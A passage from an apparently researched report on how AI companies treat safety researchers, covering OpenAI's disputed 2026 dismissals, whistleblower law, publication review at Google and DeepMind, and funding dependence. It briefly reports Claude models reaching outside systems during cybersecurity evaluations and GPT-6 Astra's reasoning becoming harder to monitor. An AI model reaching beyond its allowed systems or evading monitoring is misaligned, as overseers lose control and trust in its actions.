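The three researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak said the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job. He later said he was accused of contacting a third party through "unsanctioned channels". Wang said the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

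According to Wang, OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

The three sent OpenAI's safety leadership a letter, which they published on 8 October, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). They asked for little for themselves, but urged OpenAI to go ahead with embedding outside evaluators, keep its models monitorable, and let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. They also asked it to explain how staff may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

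OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the letter about monitorability and promised to announce contracts with outside evaluators within weeks. As thezvi observed, OpenAI would have expressed support for the three recommendations whether or not it meant it.

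| Point | The researchers | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Signal | Korbak used it with Greenblatt | Signal was not an approved channel | Agreed |
| Disappearing messages | A basic security practice in Silicon Valley | Unapproved use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals | Disputed whether it was serious |
| Balesni's contact with Greenblatt | OpenAI had authorised it, and he removed the secrets | Its statement gives no answer on this | Undisclosed |
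| Leaking confidential information | None of the three ever did | They "mishandled" information, on more than one occasion | Disputed |
| Wang and the executive's email | An accident that she reported at once | The access itself was not the problem | Disputed what the problem was |
| The further breach of trust | They received nothing specific in writing | It prefers to keep employment matters private | Undisclosed |
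| Safety advocacy as the cause | Yes | No | Disputed |

### Whether the dismissals were retaliation

Some elements of retaliation are easy to establish. All three had raised safety concerns, OpenAI knew it, and losing a job would deter most people from raising such concerns. The dispute is about whether they lost their jobs because they raised these concerns, and whether the law protected them for doing so.

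OpenAI's stated reason is at least partly true, because Korbak used an app that the company had not approved, and OpenAI may have believed the rest. But its later answers make the reason harder to assess. The researchers had heard that the problems were Signal and access to an email inbox. OpenAI then said that Signal was not the only reason and that access to the inbox was not the problem, but it did not say what else they had done. Beyond the use of Signal, that leaves only a general charge of mishandling sensitive information, which nobody outside the company can check.

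OpenAI's general charge stayed roughly the same from its first comment to its last. Its explanations differed, but this does not show that it kept changing its story, since three people can break the same policy in different ways.

OpenAI may also have had a better reason to object to disappearing messages than the one it gave. Korbak was working on the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, which state attorneys general had written to OpenAI about in August, and a company that expects a legal investigation generally has to preserve relevant messages. But if this was the concern, OpenAI could easily have told him so in writing.

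Protecting the researchers' privacy is a poor reason for OpenAI to keep quiet about the dismissals, although employers often keep quiet for that reason. The researchers had already published what they were told, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns. OpenAI may have other reasons, such as avoiding a lawsuit or protecting the secret at issue. thezvi suggests that the company may also have learned from Aschenbrenner's case, in which stating the reason explicitly made it look worse.

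How OpenAI treated other staff would be the most useful evidence, and there is some on each side. All three had criticised the company or the industry in public, apparently without punishment at the time. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. More than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed the July letter, and OpenAI plainly did not dismiss all the signatories on its staff. This supports its claim that speaking out was not enough to get somebody fired. But investigators questioned more people than these three. If others had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why it treated three of its most prominent advocates of outside scrutiny differently.

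Dismissal would be proportionate for giving a reporter the design of an unreleased model, but excessive for using the wrong app to do an assigned job, particularly if the rules were as unclear as the researchers say. OpenAI could have given a warning or moved the conversations to an approved channel.

The timing is weak evidence for either side. The researchers had been raising concerns for months, but the dismissals came soon after a serious leak, and most companies would have investigated anyone who knew the leaked information and talked to outsiders.

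Former employees have pointed to a pattern instead. Girish Sastry, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that the company "throws around vague explanations, expecting the story to fade". Sayidali and colleagues add a case from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. The pattern is worth noticing, but safety researchers are paid to raise concerns, so almost any whom OpenAI fires, for whatever reason, will have raised some. Comparing the dismissal rates of outspoken and quiet staff on the same teams would be a better test, but only OpenAI could do it.

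Retaliation is therefore possible but unproven. Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI told them it was dismissing them over their dealings with outside safety organisations. If their accounts are accurate, OpenAI has more or less admitted why it acted, and their main difficulty may be showing that the law protects those conversations. Without that protection, the admission does OpenAI little harm.

### The recording device, and pressure from government

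In another security incident at OpenAI, staff found a recording device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October, the day OpenAI defended the dismissals, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The government had not charged him with foreign espionage or said whether he was working for anyone, the Washington Post reported in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

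Nothing public connects Alfozan with the three researchers. OpenAI checked their phones about a week before it fired them, probably before anyone found the device, so the discovery doesn't explain the leak inquiry. It might have made executives less forgiving while they were deciding what to do. The case makes OpenAI's fear of spying look well founded, and it also gives an example of a clear explanation. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that OpenAI publicly described what it believed Alfozan had done and said it had fired him.

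On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firing of three people they called "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information.

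The lawmakers' letter also described a warning from two employees, who told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time, according to the New York Times report that the lawmakers cited. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its answer to an earlier letter from Casar. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees, but a reply like that might lead staff to take their concerns outside the company.

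The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November, but their letter has no legal force. Democrats may soon be able to compel answers, because they won both chambers of Congress that month and can issue subpoenas from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, joked that they would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for the subpoenas.

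OpenAI announced outside evaluators on 16 November, as promised. All three researchers objected that the terms gave less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged and would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he had asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer, thezvi reports.

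California sued OpenAI on the same day over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the case reaches discovery, the state could ask for records of what employees warned about and how managers reacted.

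### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

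Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The next day it disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators embedded access. Neither step was necessarily a response to Coxon, and companies usually take more than a day to prepare an incident disclosure. But Amodei conceded much of the general point that development was moving too fast, and neither article describes any attempt by Anthropic to discredit Coxon or threaten him with legal action.

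This compares well with OpenAI's conduct a month later, but the cases are not very alike. Coxon had resigned, so Anthropic could not fire him. He published opinions, and nobody accused him of revealing a design. A fairer test would be how Anthropic treats a current employee who discusses an unreleased model with an outside researcher on Signal. Anthropic has at least told its staff what they may and may not share with METR, which is the kind of rule the three researchers asked OpenAI to write.

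### What the law protects

Employment in California is normally at will, meaning that a company can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. A dismissed critic therefore needs a specific statute to rely on. Sayidali and colleagues note that the US has no single federal whistleblower law, and that most state laws protect only people who report illegal conduct.

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but a contractor would not, and an engineer on a product team who found the same danger might not. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic" risk, which roughly means that a single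 incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, so a warning that predicted it exactly might not have met this threshold. An employee would have been safer reporting a breach of OpenAI's own safety framework, which can violate SB 53.

The law also protects only reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include private evaluators such as METR. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

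Balesni's case shows how much this omission could matter. His conversations with a board member and an executive might count as protected reports, if he told them about a danger that met the threshold, but sharing his proposal with Greenblatt would not. If he sued and showed that the internal conversations contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. It could cite his contact with Greenblatt as one such reason.

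Federal trade secret law has a similar limit. It gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. An employee therefore takes less legal risk by describing a secret design to a prosecutor than to an AI safety expert, even though the expert is more likely to understand it.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold. It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law and the danger fell short of 50 casualties. It would also protect former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

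The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

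Even if the bill passes, it would not clearly cover a conversation with METR. As introduced, it protects reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and to people working for the company who supervise the employee or can deal with the problem. An evaluator hired by the company could arguably count as one of those people. It would be harder to argue that METR works for the company, because it is unpaid and insists on its independence. The bill could also protect evaluators themselves. One who counted as a contractor could report a danger to the government with some protection against losing the contract.

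Congress might also replace the state rules. The draft Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower protections. It would also bring frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to a sponsor's office quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its sponsors have since split it into separate bills, so employees could lose the state protections if Congress passed the part that overrides state law but not the part that protects whistleblowers.

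The European Union's rules are broader in several respects. Its Whistleblower Directive protects workers, contractors and former staff who reasonably believe that what they report is true, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, so handling such a risk carelessly can be a breach. If someone who reported a breach then suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that it was not retaliating. Someone working in San Francisco would struggle to use these rules, though, because EU countries apply them through national laws.

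Under the directive, people can report inside the company or to a public authority, and they can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. A private conversation with an evaluator does not count as any of these. But the directive lets a company appoint an outsider to run its internal reporting channel, and the preamble mentions auditors as one option. If a developer appointed METR, an employee's report to METR would count as an internal report and get full protection.

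American companies could copy this arrangement without waiting for Congress by naming their embedded evaluators as recipients of staff safety concerns and promising in writing not to punish anyone who reports to them. California could make the protection binding by adding evaluators to SB 53's list of recipients. In September 2026 it passed a law creating a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, so it could limit the protection to certified organisations that had agreed to keep trade secrets confidential. Employees could then warn an evaluator working inside their company without relying on the company's goodwill, though SB 53 would still not protect an employee who gave a design to a reporter.

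## Company control of research funding and publication

An AI company's staff usually need its permission to publish, so it seldom has to dismiss researchers to keep their findings private. It has less power over outside researchers, but it may fund their work, provide them with computing power or hope to hire them.

### How publication review works

Before a company's researchers submit a paper to a journal or conference, colleagues normally check it for trade secrets. They can approve the paper, ask for changes or refuse it. If they refuse, the authors can rewrite the paper, abandon it, or resign and try to publish it elsewhere. AI companies have sought similar control over outside evaluators' reports, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, but they have more power over researchers whose salaries they pay.

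In 2020 Google added a second stage of review for research on "sensitive topics". Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they pursued subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) also listed China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services as sensitive. Lawyers clearly have a role when a paper might expose private data, but a public relations team seems to have little to add to a study of bias beyond advice on how it will make the company look.

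Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. Shortly before a study on content recommendation software was published, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that they should not hide from the real challenges.

Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of one of the three papers, later emailed hundreds of colleagues about what the lawyers had changed in it. He and his co-authors had studied how to extract text that a language model had memorised in training. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reports that the lawyers replaced "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks". They also made the researchers remove the finding that the AI had leaked copyrighted content, along with references to Google technology. Google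 replied that it had no issue with the paper's subject and had corrected inaccurate legal terms. That could explain the removal of "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it hardly explains replacing "dangers" with "risks", and removing a finding goes well beyond correcting terms.

### Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the Gender Shades audit, was co-leading Google's ethical AI team by 2020. That autumn she and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, submitted a conference paper titled "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with several co-authors, most of them at Google. Google had a stake in the answer because its search engine already used BERT, a large language model.

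Bender gave a draft to MIT Technology Review, which summarised it in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Bender and her co-authors warned that training large models used a lot of energy, that the training text was too vast for anyone to check properly for racist or sexist language, and that the money might be better spent on other kinds of AI. They also feared that fluent text would fool people into thinking the machine understood what it wrote.

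Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper. She and Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, described how this happened in emails that Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months, she said, those staff only asked her for updates. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her manager could only read the objections to her from a confidential document, and she was not supposed to know who had written it. She sent a detailed reply and got no answer.

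Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had shared this one a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. A team then found that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on making models more efficient and less biased. Both accounts of the timing could be true, because the authors could have told the policy staff about the paper before entering it for review.

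Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". It is not publicly known whether Gebru's paper went through the sensitive-topics process.

Dean had a factual point about energy. The draft cited a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one elaborate way of designing a language model would emit 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, compared with 1,438 pounds for training BERT once. In February 2021 Dean complained to staff about citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". That April a team led by David Patterson, mostly at Google, calculated that the larger estimate was 88 times too high, which would make it about 7,100 pounds. But Strubell's team had made its estimate from outside Google, and Google published its recalculation only after it had refused Gebru's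 paper. Adding the better figure would have been more proportionate than withdrawing the paper.

After the refusal, Gebru emailed her managers a list of conditions for staying at Google. According to Dean, she wanted the names of everyone he had consulted and their exact feedback, and wrote that she would otherwise leave and work on an end date. He told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

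Gebru replied, "I hadn't resigned", according to Information Age. She said she had asked for simple conditions and planned to respond after her holiday. In the meantime, she had sent colleagues another email that described how the paper was treated and urged them to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing changed. According to Fortune (2020), she said her managers called that email "inconsistent with the duties of a manager" and ended her employment immediately.

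By both accounts, she had raised the possibility of leaving. But even in Dean's version, she offered to agree an end date, so her immediate departure was Google's choice. It is less clear how much the paper influenced that choice, because her email to colleagues gave Google a separate reason.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Google finished an internal inquiry in February 2021 but declined to reveal its findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). On the same day, it fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. According to Fortune (2021), Google said she had copied confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell, who had also worked on the paper, said she had acted to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal.

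The paper came out anyway, without Google's name on it. Mitchell's lawyer said she had removed her name on the company's orders, and the published version credited "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The dispute probably brought the paper far more readers. Bender, who has tenure, asked MIT Technology Review not to name the other Google authors for fear of repercussions.

Dean told Google staff that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing", and the company began testing a questionnaire to identify risky papers so that most would need no extra vetting. Dastin and Dave heard a recording in which Zoubin Ghahramani, the research director responsible for clarifying the rules, said Google needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

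### The embargo at Google DeepMind

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, competition became a larger reason for holding papers back. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, in 2017. By 2023 Google was telling its researchers to delay papers until it had used the findings in its own products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. OpenAI was also publishing less, and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever cited safety, saying it made no sense to share the workings of something that would become extremely powerful.

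On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which by then did most of Google's AI research, had further tightened its publication rules. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals to publish, and papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

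*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that three former scientists said DeepMind was reluctant to release studies in which its Gemini model looked weaker than competing models. A company has a right to keep valuable designs from its competitors, but that doesn't explain this reluctance, because such comparisons would not help anyone build a better model.

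Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. That would be odd if DeepMind's only aim was to make Google look good. It may have wanted to avoid trading attacks with OpenAI. Whatever its reason, ChatGPT users did not learn of the weaknesses from DeepMind.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, and did not deny the embargo. The account still comes from unnamed people, and it doesn't establish how many of the delayed papers concerned safety. A study of a safety flaw in a model, if delayed six months, could appear after most customers had stopped using the model. xAI, for example, replaced Grok 4 after about four months.

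### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left the company in September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member of his team had left.

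Miles Brundage had made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He led its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for very advanced AI. He said so many people now reviewed the company's publications that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded his team and reassigned its economic research group. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Aaron Chatterji, the chief economist hired around then, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Lehane's job is to persuade governments and the public, and he had helped set up the super PAC Leading the Future. An economist who works under him would not necessarily distort results, but readers have reason to ask who decides which results OpenAI publishes.

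Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He wrote that OpenAI, as the leading company putting AI into the world, was "expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should propose a remedy whenever it reports a problem, which is reasonable unless it delays the report until a remedy is ready. A spokesperson said OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team analysed both benefits and disruptions.

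A company cannot rebut a charge of selective publication by doing more research. Suppose an AI tool saves workers no time, and a company runs many studies of it, each with a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation is five percentage points. About half will show some saving. If the company publishes only those, the average published saving will be 5 × √(2/π), or about four points, even though each study was conducted honestly. Running twice as many studies would not reduce this bias.

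But nobody has shown that OpenAI selects its results this way. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo describes a finished study that OpenAI refused to release. A favourable report did come out, saying that AI saved workers 40 to 60 minutes a day, but an unbiased team might have produced it too. eWeek contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive often warns of job losses, but a chief executive's speeches are poor evidence of how a company reviews its economists' papers. Anthropic should have to answer the same questions as OpenAI.

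### Grants, credits and jobs

Researchers outside AI companies can publish what they like, but many of them need resources that the companies have. Grants pay for staff, free credits cover the thousands of requests needed to test a model at scale, and computing power lets universities train their own models. Some researchers also want data. OpenAI, for example, brings professors onto its economic research team part-time as "economists in residence", which may give them better access than other economists to evidence about how people use ChatGPT.

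The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, said in a job advertisement titled *Head of Econ Lab* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year in several areas, including the effects of AI on jobs and making society more resilient to AI. The Foundation is legally separate from the company but holds a large stake in it, so researchers who take its money to study whether AI destroys jobs will have a funder that gains financially when OpenAI sells more AI.

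The best-known measurement of this kind of dependence is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They checked the CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or fellowships from 14 technology companies. They could establish the funding of 83, of whom 48 (58%) had taken company money at some point. The share for all 135 could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 52 had, to 74%, if all of them had.

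The Abdallas also looked at 33 academics who worked on the ethics of AI. Once they included internships, sabbaticals and joint appointments, 32 had some financial tie to the industry. This count treats a small grant from ten years earlier the same as a laboratory that a company funds today. Only one academic had no ties, which is too few for a comparison that could show whether the ties changed what anyone wrote.

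The prospect of a job can influence people who have never taken a company's money. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that AI companies now offer elite researchers salaries more often associated with professional athletes. Suppose a job at one of these companies pays $300,000 a year more than a university post, and a doctoral student thinks that publishing a critical paper would cut the chance of an offer by five percentage points. By the student's estimate, publishing has an expected cost of $15,000 for each year in the job, whether or not the company would hold the paper against them.

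Criticism that shows technical skill can help a researcher get a job at an AI company, perhaps especially when it is about another company or the industry in general. Google hired Gebru after she had helped expose faults in its competitors' facial analysis software, and OpenAI hired Korbak and Balesni after they had led a paper on keeping models' reasoning readable.

### What the data can detect

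Company money could affect which topics researchers choose, how they word their conclusions, and who stays in the field. Each effect needs different evidence, and the best available data are on topic choice.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues compared the research output of five AI companies with that of six leading American universities. They found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, such as testing and alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend), and gave less attention to problems in use, such as bias. Misinformation, addictive features and copyright got little attention.

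The count is evidence that companies and universities publish on different topics, but it doesn't establish why. A company might study alignment because its staff know most about it or think it matters most. The count also covers only published papers, so it would be the same whether a company's reviewers refused every paper on copyright or nobody there was interested in the subject. Universities also take industry money, so comparing them with companies could understate that money's influence.

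Changes to wording are harder to study, because researchers need an earlier draft to see what a reviewer changed. Carlini's email is valuable because it shows the authors' words beside the lawyers', but it covers only one paper. The influence of grants is even harder to detect, because an academic who expects to apply again may choose milder words in the first draft, leaving no earlier version to compare.

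Finding out which researchers stay in the field would require following the same people for years. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Those figures cover all of AI, not safety research specifically, and do not show whether companies hired potential critics or only people who would never have criticised them. *Fortune* reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, but some safety researchers who leave a developer do the same kind of work elsewhere, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024.

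A clear link between company funding and friendly conclusions may not mean that the funding influenced the conclusions, because companies may simply choose researchers who already agree with them. Researchers could test this by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. If the winners later criticised the company less, the money would be the likely reason. Only the funder has the list of applicants who narrowly missed, so researchers would need the AI company's help to make this comparison.

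### Embarrassing findings and company data

AI companies do publish findings that embarrass them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become much harder to monitor, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached outside systems during tests. DeepMind released a 145-page paper on AI safety the week its embargo became public, and acknowledged in it that human-level AI could cause severe harm (Fortune, 2025).

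These examples show that reviewers don't stop everything unwelcome. The DeepMind paper is the weakest evidence, because a warning about future AI in general harms Google less than a study in which Gemini does badly. OpenAI's admission about Astra is better evidence, since it concerned a product that OpenAI was about to sell. But outsiders would probably have noticed that problem soon after the release, and published findings don't show how many others a company withheld. A company could partly fill this gap by reporting each year how many papers its reviewers refused and why.

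Some questions are also impossible to study without a company's help. An economist can survey people about how they use ChatGPT, but only OpenAI can check their answers against what they typed. Strubell's team worked carefully from outside Google and still seems to have misestimated its energy use by a factor of 88. A university that refused all company money, data and computing power would be more independent, but it would know much less about the largest models.

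### Critics' own funders

Research groups that take no money from AI companies usually rely on foundations and rich donors, and losing a foundation's grant can end a small group as quickly as losing a company's. METR, for example, relies on continued donations. A researcher whose funder worries mainly about catastrophic risk may hesitate to publish evidence that the risk is small, for the same reason that an AI company's economist may hesitate to publish evidence of job losses.

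Some major donors to AI safety research have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are among the field's largest donors. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. A nonprofit that depends on their grants might therefore hesitate to criticise Anthropic, even if it has never taken money from an AI company. These investments don't show that either man has used his grants to protect Anthropic, just as an OpenAI grant doesn't show that an economist has been corrupted. But a safety group that asks economists to disclose their ties to OpenAI should also disclose its own donors' stakes in Anthropic.

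## Measuring the effect on the openness of safety research

A researcher who drops a project for fear of a lawsuit usually leaves no record, such as a rejected paper or a court file, and often nobody else knew about the idea. Measuring a chilling effect therefore requires estimating how much research researchers would have done without the fear.

Counting published papers misses some of the loss, because a study of a tame subject counts the same as the riskier one it replaced. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions with people who test AI models, and report that many began only after someone else had, then stayed within what that person had done without repercussions. Testers also had reason to choose tamer subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, and to share sensitive findings only with close contacts.

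The number of reprisals is an unreliable measure of openness, because fear of reprisal reduces the number of researchers who publish criticism. Suppose 500 researchers publish criticism in one year and companies retaliate against 2% of them, which makes 10 cases. The next year, the rate rises to 10% but only 50 researchers still publish criticism, which makes 5 cases. The number of reprisals has halved, although each remaining critic faces five times the risk. Longpre and colleagues cited no lawsuit by an AI developer against a safety researcher, which could mean that developers are unlikely to sue or that the threat of a lawsuit keeps researchers from publishing criticism.

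### The decision to publish

In a simple model, publishing is worthwhile for a researcher if the expected benefit (B) exceeds the effort and expense of the work (C) plus the probability of reprisal (p) times the loss a reprisal would cause (L), or B > C + pL.

The numbers in this example are invented. A three-person nonprofit and a university team are each considering the same study of an AI model. The study would cost each of them $20,000, and each values publication at $40,000. Both estimate a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 to fight.

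The university could pay the $500,000 bill, so the threat adds 2% of that, or $10,000, to its costs. This brings the total to $30,000, and the university publishes. The nonprofit has $150,000 in the bank, so the bill would close it. Its staff value everything they hope to do in the coming years at $2 million, so the threat adds 2% of that, or $40,000. This brings their total to $60,000, and they drop the study.

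The nonprofit's staff are no more timid than the university's, but the nonprofit has more to lose from the same lawsuit. It should therefore drop the study if the risk of being sued is above 1%, while the university can accept a risk of up to 4%. Insurance costing a little over $10,000 could cover the nonprofit's bill and make the study worthwhile again, but insurers refused to cover the founder of the Midas Project.

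The probability in this rule is the researcher's own estimate. One well-publicised lawsuit can therefore stop many projects, even if the company never meant to sue anyone else. Researchers may resume those projects if the company clearly promises not to sue.

### Why silence does not always look bad

Companies also decide what to publish about themselves. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, in theory, a firm will disclose all the facts if it can do so at no cost and outsiders can verify them, because outsiders will treat silence as bad news.

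If 100 AI companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and all keep quiet, outsiders assume that each one scores about 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing its score. Once those companies have published, outsiders assume that the silent ones average 25, so the companies above 25 publish too. This continues until only the very worst companies have nothing to gain by publishing.

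xAI's missing system card roughly fits the theory. Everyone knew that developers normally published one, its absence looked bad, and xAI produced a card six weeks later.

Usually, though, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has anything to withhold. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose that 25 of the 100 companies never ran the safety test, and outsiders don't know which ones. Companies now publish only scores above about 33, so the 25 tested companies with lower scores stay silent along with the 25 untested ones. The silent companies that ran the test average about 17, and the untested ones would average 50, so outsiders estimate every silent company's score at about 33, and a company that scored 10 is better off not publishing.

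Disclosure also carries risks that the theory leaves out. Details of a model's training can help competitors, and revealing a weakness can help attackers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that a review could help prove negligence in court if it showed that a company knew about a possible harm and did not respond properly. Outsiders also cannot verify many published results and have to take them on trust. Some customers may not care enough about safety to punish a company for staying silent.

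Critics can partly make up for the theory's main failure. If a former employee reveals that a company ran a certain test, but not the result, others can draw conclusions from the company's silence. If the company stops employees from revealing even that, it can withhold a bad result with less damage to its reputation.

### Asking people whether they are afraid

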